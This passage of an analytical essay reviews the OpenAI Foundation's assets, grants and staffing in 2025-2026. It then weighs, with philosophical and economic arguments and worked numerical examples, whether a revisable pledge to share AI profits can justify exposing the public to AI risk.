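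Nearly all of the 2025 money went out in a single round of grants. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that 208 American nonprofits shared $40.5 million, an average of about $195,000 each, for work such as training young people for technology jobs and supporting veterans' mental health. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the total "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits".

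No law requires the Foundation to give faster. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name, so it is exempt from the rule that most large American foundations must pay out at least 5 percent of their assets each year. On $167 billion, 5 percent would be about $8.4 billion a year.

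The filing also helps to show the size of the warrant in the recapitalization, since OpenAI hasn't said how many shares it covers. The $26.8 billion in rights is presumably the warrant's value. If the Foundation still owned 26 percent of the company at the end of 2025, the warrant was worth about another 5 percent. Counting only the shares therefore understates what the nonprofit received by roughly a sixth, though the $26.8 billion is an estimate and the warrant may pay nothing until 2040.

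OpenAI still gives only the original figure of 26 percent for the Foundation's stake. After dilution, the stake is probably about 23 percent, which would be worth around $290 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December.

### The $25 billion commitment

At the time of the recapitalization, the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. It set no deadline, and Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted in December that it had not said how quickly it would spend the money. In June 2026 Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, said only that the Foundation would spend it "in the years ahead" (*Resilience in the age of AI*).

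In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, a firmer target than its $25 billion commitment. At that pace, spending $25 billion would take 25 years, and in practice longer, because the $1 billion also covers jobs and community programmes outside that commitment.

The Foundation seems to be ahead of this target. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to early December and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The approvals equal about 0.6 percent of its 2025 holdings, far below 5 percent but 24 times its 2025 grants.

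The main programmes it announced in 2026 account for roughly three quarters of that sum:

| Purpose | Amount | Part of the $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research | $100 million | Yes |
| AI resilience | over $130 million | Yes |
| Public health data | over $125 million | Yes |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | No |
| Community nonprofits in the United States | $59.5 million | No |
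| Weather forecasts for small farmers | $60 million | Unclear |

The first three rows add up to about $355 million, or 1.4 percent of the $25 billion. Some of the money in the table may still be planned rather than granted. In June Zaremba was "working to finalize" the resilience grants and promised to announce them soon, but in late September the OpenAI Foundation still linked to his June essay as the latest news on that programme. These grants matter especially to the exposed, because the programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, and a grant that makes one of these disasters less likely helps even people who will never receive any money.

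The public can see more of what the health money is for. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names three of the recipients. OpenADMET will build open datasets for predicting how the body absorbs a drug and where the drug goes. Problems with either are one reason so many drug candidates fail in trials. CTD Commons will try to acquire the regulatory files of abandoned drug programmes and publish them. The University of North Carolina will collect data from hundreds of tumours to help researchers design personalised cancer vaccines.

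These grants are a good use of charitable money. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some valuable datasets are never created because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. A drug company would indeed gain little by publishing records that its rivals could use. OpenAI may benefit too, since better data makes AI more useful to biologists, but its competitors can use the same data.

The jobs programme is the largest in the table and the most relevant to people whose work AI replaces. The Foundation does not list it among the three "initial priority programs" on its home page, although Zaremba wrote that it runs separately because of the size of the economic transition.

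### A charity without staff

The OpenAI Foundation dates its "initial hires" to March 2026, five months after it became one of the richest charities in the world. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also testified at Musk's trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, though he might not have known whom it employed.

Taylor announced five senior hires. Zaremba and Anna Makanju, who leads the work with other nonprofits, came directly from OpenAI. Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, had been an early member of the company. Robert Kaiden, the finance chief, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the health programme, is the experienced grantmaker among them. He oversaw more than $500 million in grants at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, and the Foundation hopes to commit at least twice that much in a year.

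The nonprofit was still building its team in August, when it described its staff as small and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations to set up the systems for making grants on this scale. The staff shortage is a reasonable explanation for slow giving in early 2026. But OpenAI had been planning since December 2024 to leave the nonprofit with a large fortune and a charitable programme, so it could have started hiring much sooner.

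### Free ChatGPT

OpenAI's leaders put more weight on access than on grants. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. It changed daily life in ways that depended on what people chose to use it for, first light and then pumps, refrigerators and radios. They want AI to be available to everyone "to use as much as they need". On this view, OpenAI is already sharing the benefits on a huge scale. Of the 1.2 billion people it says use its services each week, about 1.1 billion, more than an eighth of the world's population, pay nothing.

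This argument deserves serious attention because free access is very likely worth much more to users than all the grants the Foundation approved in 2026, though nobody knows the true figure. If the average free user were willing to pay 10 cents a month, free access would be worth about $1.3 billion a year, which is already more than the grants. At $5 a month, it would be worth $66 billion. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that people tend to focus on the money, and that whether the product serves humanity is "an equally important piece".

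A product can benefit its users without giving them a share of the company's gains. OpenAI has commercial reasons to offer a free version of ChatGPT, because some free users later subscribe and a large audience attracts investors. Google has offered free search and email for decades without a charter promising to benefit humanity. If OpenAI would have offered free ChatGPT without its pledge, then users have free access because of commercial incentives rather than the pledge.

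For now, OpenAI's investors are in effect paying for free users' access, because those users cost the company money while it is losing billions of dollars a month. But the investors expect to get their money back, and OpenAI has not promised to keep any particular level of service free. Free access also does little for some of the people with the most to lose. An illustrator whose clients switch to AI images can use the same free tools as everyone else, but they don't replace her income.

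Many people can't make much use of the product even when it is free. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* warned that billions of people were not benefiting from AI and that the leading models worked well in only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) gives an example from Malawi, where a model with poor data might translate a pregnant woman's report that her water has broken as "thrown away water". A midwife who relied on that translation could miss the start of labour.

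The OpenAI Foundation has joined the coalition that the Gates Foundation formed to fix this. The coalition has 60 members, including Google and Anthropic, and aims to reach more than 3 billion people over five years. When the members announced it, they were still working out how to run it.

### A say in how AI is used

Altman and Pachocki also write that the future should be shaped by people and societies, "not only by the companies building the most capable systems". OpenAI's main attempt to consult the public about its charitable side was a temporary commission on the nonprofit, convened in spring 2025. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who had helped create the California Endowment when a nonprofit health insurer became a for-profit company.

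The commission held forums across California. *OpenAI Announces People-First AI Fund* (2025) reports that more than 100 organisations and over 500 individuals, "representing more than 7 million Americans", took part in the commission's listening sessions. The 7 million presumably includes members of the organisations that attended, most of whom would not have spoken to the commission themselves.

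OpenAI created a $50 million community fund, as the commission had recommended, and later added another $50 million. But the commission also called for a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial aims, and the two boards still overlap almost completely. The recommendations were not binding, and the commission disbanded after its report. Its task was to advise on charitable giving, so even if OpenAI had followed all its advice, the public would have had little say over which models the company releases or who may use them.

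OpenAI has subpoenaed some of its organised critics, and its Foundation has funded at least one. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, demanding internal communications and looking for links to Musk. A company may reasonably want to know whether a rival is paying for a campaign against it, but a small charity that receives such a demand may decide that criticising OpenAI is too expensive. Ross called the subpoenas "distressing". The OpenAI Foundation also gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of religious and community groups that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. PICO's director told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant placed no limits on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities, and that PICO would remain active in the coalition.

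In mid-2026 there were also talks about a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI, but it is unclear whether they will lead to anything. At the company's $852 billion valuation that May, the stake would have been worth about $43 billion. If the United States held it, that would be roughly $125 for each American and nothing for people in other countries. If OpenAI issued new shares to create the stake, the Foundation's share of the company would fall from about 23 percent to about 22 percent.

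Such a stake would give an elected government a direct claim on OpenAI's profits, which no government had under the profit cap. The public would still have little say, because only the Foundation can appoint the directors of the business. A government can already influence OpenAI through laws, and owning $43 billion of its shares might make officials less willing to pass strict ones.

### Who counts as "all of humanity"

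Most of the grants whose recipients the Foundation has named went to the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people. The Foundation's community fund is for nonprofits based there. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 winners of the latest $50 million, spread across 35 states and Washington, D.C. They include a legal aid office in Bakersfield that is testing AI for client intake and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable. Few of the people exposed to the risks of AI live near these organisations, though the causes are good and an American charity naturally starts with organisations it can easily check.

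Where a recipient is located matters less when the grant pays for research. If scientists in North Carolina publish data that leads to a better cancer vaccine, patients in Kenya could benefit as much as patients in Ohio, provided they can get it at an affordable price. The Foundation can require its grantees to share their data, but it will find it much harder to control what a company charges years later for a drug developed from that data.

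The clearest exception to the American focus is the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, a $60 million programme for low- and middle-income countries. AI has made accurate weather forecasts much cheaper to produce, and governments can send them to farmers deciding when to plant, harvest or fertilise. The programme accounts for about 8 percent of the money in the table above, almost the same as the 2026 grants to American community groups.

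A second international programme has no recipients yet. In October the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation launched a $50 million initiative for organisations that help city governments around the world use AI, and applications closed on November 29. The two foundations hope to reach up to 100 million city residents, or 50 cents each. That could be enough for something like the flood-alert system that Rockefeller supports in Rio de Janeiro, where warning one more household costs very little.

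## What a revisable pledge can justify

The OpenAI Foundation has paid out only a small part of what it holds, and OpenAI expects most of the gains from advanced AI to come later. People who bear the risk today therefore have to judge the pledge mainly as a promise. A developer could use such a promise in an argument like this:

1. A company may impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it if they get a fair share of the gains.
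2. Our company will give them a fair share.
3. So our company may impose the risk.

OpenAI's leaders tend to make these points separately. Altman says the good will far outweigh the bad, and the company promises to share the benefits. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject either the moral claim about fair shares or the prediction that the company will pay.

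### When a fair share can excuse a risk

Sven Ove Hansson defends a version of the moral claim in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions and asks what could override it.

Hansson objects to the way risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total harms, because this lets one person's gain justify another person's danger. A polluting factory may make Sweden richer overall while its neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive little of the money. But a rule that nobody may face a risk unless she benefits from it herself would stop all traffic, since a stranger's car trip doesn't benefit the pedestrians he passes.

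Hansson's solution is to look at the whole system of risks. A pedestrian can accept other people's cars because she may drive too. She can accept smoke from a factory whose products she never buys if people elsewhere accept the smoke from making what she buys. Such a system could still be unfair, for instance if one class had all the safe jobs and the other was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that a risk to someone is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to ...". He calls this proposal preliminary. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, writes that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights has not got beyond "philosophical sketches".

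A pledge to share profits could help a developer satisfy Hansson's rule. Drivers expose each other to similar risks, but a bus driver in Lima can't expose OpenAI's staff to a risk comparable to the one they may create for her. For the system to be fair to her, she has to benefit in some other way, such as through money, medicine or useful products. Read strictly, the rule also requires the fair system to exist while she bears the risk, so a promise to build one later would not be enough. A more generous reader could count the promise, but only for as much as it is likely to deliver.

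The rival view is that no later benefit can justify risking people's lives without their consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström writes that the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked very few or perhaps none of the world's eight billion people. If the passengers refused, promising them half of his next fare would not make the jump acceptable.

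A share of profits is also a strange form of compensation for a risk of death. A miner's family receives a death benefit if he is killed, but a profit share pays only if the disaster doesn't happen and people are alive to collect it.

However, it is hard to require everyone's consent. Hansson points out that you could then veto my car and I could veto your coal heating, which would create "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts this point about large engineering projects and asks for democratic consent instead. His later essay *Full speed ahead!* suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. There is some public support for such a requirement. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific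 consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". But a majority can vote to endanger a minority, so a vote would not give each person the protection that consent gives a patient before surgery.

The strict view is much more convincing for large risks than for small ones. Nobody needs a stranger's permission to drive to work. Hansson, following Robert Nozick, notes that theories of rights offer no principled threshold at which a risk becomes large enough to matter, but some cases are clear without one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. Even assuming that companies and governments would adopt cost-effective safeguards, respondents put the probability of catastrophe above 5 percent for each risk. If they are roughly right, AI is much closer to the drawbridge than to the drive to work, and a share of the profits can't replace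 consent. The pledge carries more weight for someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or who accepts Hansson's rule even for large risks.

### If the benefit is a longer life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a case for accepting high risks that doesn't depend on anybody sharing profits. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since 170,000 people die every day as things are. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would lead to medicine that stops ageing. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

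(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If successful AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 percent.

Bostrom assumes that the medicine reaches everybody. He discusses differences between old and young and between rich and poor, but leaves who might gain "disproportionate profits and glory" outside his scope. But the result depends heavily on access. Suppose a person has only a one in ten chance of getting the medicine and otherwise lives 40 years. Her limit falls from 97 percent to 77 percent. With a one in a hundred chance, it falls to 25 percent. If the medicine adds only 20 years and she has a one in ten chance of getting it, the limit is below 5 percent.

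Even if the main benefit of AI is better health, a person still needs to know whether she will share in it. A company could keep its promise to share that benefit by selling medicine cheaply, without paying anyone a dividend. But a patient who can't afford the medicine has run the same risk from AI as one who can.

Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that most people would accept anything like these odds in return for a very long life. Bostrom's model shows when building superintelligence would lengthen the average life, but not whether anyone may make that choice for everybody else.

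### The value of a promise that may change

The prediction that a company will share its gains can be broken into four parts:

expected shared benefit = *p* × *k* × *s* × *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the company succeeds, *k* is the chance that it keeps its pledge if it succeeds, *s* is the share it has promised and *G* is the total gain. The result is the product of these four numbers, so a low *k* reduces it as much as a low *G* does. Developers tend to talk about *G*, which may be enormous.

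The following example uses invented numbers. A company has a 40 percent chance of success, would gain $20 trillion if it succeeded, and promises half of its gains to the public. Only *k* changes from row to row, and the last column shows the benefit per person for 8 billion people.

| Chance the pledge is kept (*k*) | Expected shared benefit | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4 trillion | $500 |
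| 50% | $2 trillion | $250 |
| 10% | $400 billion | $50 |
| 1% | $40 billion | $5 |

If $100 would be a fair return for the risk each person bears, the pledge is good enough only when *k* is at least 20 percent. The company could announce the same share of the same gain in every row, so people can't tell from the announcement which row they are in.

The result is an average, and Hansson gives a reason to be careful with those. Averages work well for road safety, where thousands of separate accidents even out over the years, but they are a poor guide to a single event that could kill everyone, because no later events would balance it. A high expected benefit is therefore not enough to make such a risk acceptable, but a low one shows that the pledge can't justify it.

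### Why success can make a pledge weaker

The example treats *k* as a fixed number, but it may well fall as the gains grow. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, before any annual increases, capped holders could collect a total of $275 billion. The cap would have cost them $25 billion if OpenAI had paid out $300 billion, and more than $9.7 trillion if it had paid out $10 trillion. Investors therefore had the strongest reason to get rid of the cap when the public stood to gain most from it.

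Multiplying the averages can make a pledge look much better than it is. Suppose the company in the example is equally likely, if it succeeds, to gain $2 trillion or $38 trillion, so the average is still $20 trillion. It would keep its pledge with 90 percent probability after the smaller success but only 10 percent after the larger one, so the average of *k* is 50 percent. Multiplying these averages gives $250 per person, as in the table. Calculating each case separately and then averaging the results gives only $70, because the company is less likely to keep its pledge when it has more to share.

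*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a pledge for AI companies that shows how quickly the cost can grow. A company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the next slice, up to 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of the slice after that, up to 10 percent of world output, and half of anything beyond. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion a year. If the company thinks in 2019 that it has a 1 percent chance of such profits, the commitment costs it $649 million in present value. It can afford to sign because it will probably never have to pay, but if it succeeds, it will owe about 750 times that $649 million every year.

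The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised this problem in 2020, in a critique later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He wrote that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape its pledge for a single year. Under the schedule above, the company would owe only about $1.7 trillion if world output were $268 trillion, so his figure is too high for that schedule. It fits a pledge that takes nearly everything above a fixed amount, as OpenAI's residual did. But avoiding even a $1.7 trillion payment would justify heavy legal spending, and *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that courts may lack a satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its pledge.

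Success could also make a company more likely to pay. An owner who already has $100 billion may not care much about the next $100 billion, and governments would closely watch a company with trillions in profit. A company that had publicly promised a large share might rather pay than face a hostile legislature. But these pressures depend on people knowing what the company promised, and OpenAI kept the terms of its caps private.

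OpenAI also dropped its caps long before it had any profits to share. It still needed investors' money, and investors could ask for better terms because success had begun to look likely. A pledge of this kind may therefore be most at risk during fundraising, when the public has no part in the negotiations.

### Risk now, payment later

People exposed to the risks of AI bear them before they can receive any promised benefits. If a developer trains a dangerous model in 2026 and promises to share profits in 2040, these people will have borne fourteen years of risk before they can find out whether the developer will pay. Meanwhile, the developer gains from revising the pledge and can often do so without asking them.

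The risk also grows with every new model, while the pledge may stay the same. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If each new release carried a separate 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A share of AI's benefits that seemed fair for taking one such risk would look very small for taking 35.

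*Credible Commitments*, by the economist Oliver Williamson (1983), studies how businesses make promises that others can rely on. Williamson connected such commitments with "irreversible, specialized investments" and described them as reciprocal acts that protect a relationship. The hostages in his subtitle are valuable things that one side loses if it breaks its word. For example, if a supplier builds a factory that can make parts for only one carmaker, the carmaker can then demand a lower price, because the supplier has nobody else to sell to. The supplier will feel much safer if the carmaker pays for half of the machines, since the carmaker would also lose money if the deal collapsed.

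The people exposed to the risk are in the supplier's position after the factory is built. They have already made a contribution that they can't take back or use elsewhere, and OpenAI would forfeit nothing to them by revising its pledge. Williamson's *Economics of Governance* (2005) describes parties who have to create their own mechanisms to support "otherwise problematic exchange". SoftBank did this by making half of its planned $40 billion investment depend on the recapitalization. The people exposed to the risk can't do the same, because they can't withhold their exposure until OpenAI pays.

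A developer could give the public protection closer to SoftBank's. Before releasing a powerful model, it could put shares in a trust that the developer's directors don't control. It could also give an outside representative a veto over changes to the public's share, or agree to give the trust extra voting shares if it reduced that share. Under each of these arrangements, the company would lose something if it went back on its word, and the trust would already hold its first shares while people were bearing the risk.

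There is a good argument against making such promises too rigid. In 2015 OpenAI badly underestimated how much computing power it would need, and a binding promise never to take investors might have ended its research. But a company can make a promise revisable without keeping sole power to revise it. For example, a landlord and tenant can change a lease whenever both agree, and the tenant will usually want something in return for a higher rent.

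A credible pledge could even reduce the danger. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model a race in which each company can go faster by taking less care. How careful the winner is depends on its lead over the next company and on how much companies hate to lose. If they have all promised to give away part of the prize, losing hurts less. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster is:

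safety = lead ÷ (enmity × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *d*)), up to a maximum of 1

Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster, where 1 means equally bad. The pledged share of the prize is *t*, and *d* measures how bad giving the money away seems on the same scale. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner has a 25 percent chance of avoiding disaster if no company makes a pledge. If every company pledges half the prize (*t* = 0.5) and *d* is 0.2, the chance rises to 45 percent.

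This is a strong reason to want such pledges, but OpenAI's cap was a poor match for the model. Bova and colleagues suggest a pledge that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, whereas OpenAI's cap applied only to OpenAI. They also find that companies still in the race rarely want to withdraw after learning how strong their rivals are, but a winner faces a different temptation. They acknowledge that a company with a windfall "may even gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings".

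### Broken, adapted, partly kept or too early to tell

How much anyone should trust the next pledge depends partly on how they read OpenAI's. Critics can say that OpenAI broke its pledge. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that returns above the cap "are owned by the original OpenAI Nonprofit entity", and Brockman wrote that if the company succeeded hugely, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Under the present terms, investors and employees would keep most of the profits from such a success, which an ordinary reader of the 2019 statements would not have expected.

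The main objection is that OpenAI reserved the right to update its structure and gave shares to the nonprofit in exchange. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's honesty, because a company that says openly that its plan may change has not lied when it changes the plan. But it does not make the pledge stronger. If the right to update the structure extended to removing the caps altogether, the public never had much of a commitment, and *k* was low from the beginning.

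OpenAI prefers to say that it adapted the pledge to serve the same mission. In its 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it called the recapitalization "a continuation and evolution" of a mission-driven nonprofit. The best version of this argument is that a smaller share can be worth more if it makes success more likely. In the invented example, suppose the company has a 20 percent chance of success if it keeps its promise of half the gains, and a 40 percent chance if it cuts the public's share to 26 percent. Agreeing to the change would then raise the public's expected benefit from $250 to $260 per person.

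But the company making this argument would gain from the change and would also estimate the two chances of success. Its extra capital might increase the risk as well. OpenAI can reply that two attorneys general reviewed the deal and that the nonprofit stayed in control. This reply is substantial, though neither state has published figures that would let outsiders check the price. OpenAI's comparison with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, helps it less. A nonprofit also controls Mozilla's business, but the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its main subsidiary, so it doesn't have to divide the profits with outside shareholders.

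On a more practical reading, OpenAI partly kept its pledge, and only what it has transferred should count. This reading is more favorable to OpenAI than it may seem, because at the end of 2025 the Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth $167 billion, or about $21 for every person on Earth. Someone who cares about results could reasonably prefer the shares to the residual, which had paid nothing.

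The obvious objection is that the shares have moved from one part of OpenAI to another, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also run the business. By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants, about 12 cents per person worldwide, and had paid out less than that. But the law requires it to use its assets for charity, so the shares it holds are worth more to the public than a promise about shares it has yet to receive. It is probably fairest to give the Foundation full credit for money it has paid out, less for grants it has approved, and less again for shares it holds.

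Finally, one could say that a single case shows very little. OpenAI has not announced that it has built AGI, no court has decided whether it broke a charitable trust, and Musk has promised to appeal. Another developer with steadier finances might keep a similar pledge for decades, so OpenAI's case alone does not show that companies never keep such promises.

How much one case should change someone's mind depends on what they already knew. A simple rule of probability estimates this roughly by treating past experience as a count of pledges kept and broken. If OpenAI's pledge counts as broken, someone with no idea how often companies keep such pledges should lower *k* from 50 percent to about 33 percent. Someone whose confidence is equivalent to having seen eight out of ten similar pledges kept should lower it only from 80 percent to about 73 percent. The unfinished lawsuit matters less than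 it seems, because an appeal about timing would not settle whether OpenAI kept its word.

The single case is also more informative than most because OpenAI's pledge had the unusual advantages of a formula, a nonprofit in control, and contracts that put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI still agreed to replace the formula before it had distributed any profits above the caps. A developer that offers only a statement of good intentions should therefore expect less trust, unless it can point to some other protection.

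### Five questions for any such pledge

OpenAI's experience suggests five questions to ask before treating a pledge as a reason to take a risk. The table gives the answers for the profit cap, the Foundation's current stake and the Windfall Clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

| Question | Profit cap | Foundation's stake | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a formula? | Yes, in private contracts | 26% of shares at the start, plus a warrant with unpublished terms | Yes, with published rates |
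| Who can amend it? | OpenAI and its investors | The business can shrink the stake by issuing shares | Depends on the contract |
| Must changes be disclosed? | No known duty to tell the public | California gets notice of some changes, but apparently not of dilution alone | Depends on the contract |
| Who can enforce it? | The parties, and attorneys general for the charity | Attorneys general | Depends on the contract |
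| Has anything been handed over? | Nothing from the residual | Shares, some of which have paid for grants | Small payments before profits become extreme |

Without a formula, nobody can estimate *s*, and the company can describe almost any outcome as sharing. The formula should be public and simple enough for outsiders to check. O'Keefe and colleagues also tie the payments to the size of the world economy, so that inflation and ordinary growth don't gradually extend a pledge about extraordinary profits to ordinary ones.

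The power to amend has the largest effect on *k*. If the people who would profit from a smaller public share can reduce it, the formula describes only their present intentions. A company can make its pledge much more reliable by letting an independent person or body veto amendments, provided whoever holds the veto can see the accounts and doesn't depend on the company for a job.

Disclosure is a weaker protection, but it imposes very little burden. If OpenAI had announced in 2023 that its caps would rise by 20 percent a year, critics could have objected before the first increase, though they might not have stopped it. A company that must explain each change in public will probably make fewer changes that it can't defend, and the people exposed can at least lower their estimate of *k* in time to press for stricter laws.

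Enforcement matters when the company refuses to pay. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held developers and governments mainly responsible for most AI risks, and judged other groups to be the most vulnerable. The same division weakens a pledge to share, because the people with the most reason to enforce it can rarely do so. The study concludes that relying on developers' voluntary action alone is insufficient. A contract that named an independent enforcer and paid for its lawyers in advance would partly address this problem.

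O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to make small payments even before their profits become extreme, both to show that they intend to be bound and to test whether the arrangement works. If a company pays $10 million on time for five years, people will have some evidence about how it might behave when it owes $10 billion. They will also have received money while they were bearing the risk, and the company can't take that money back by changing its plans.
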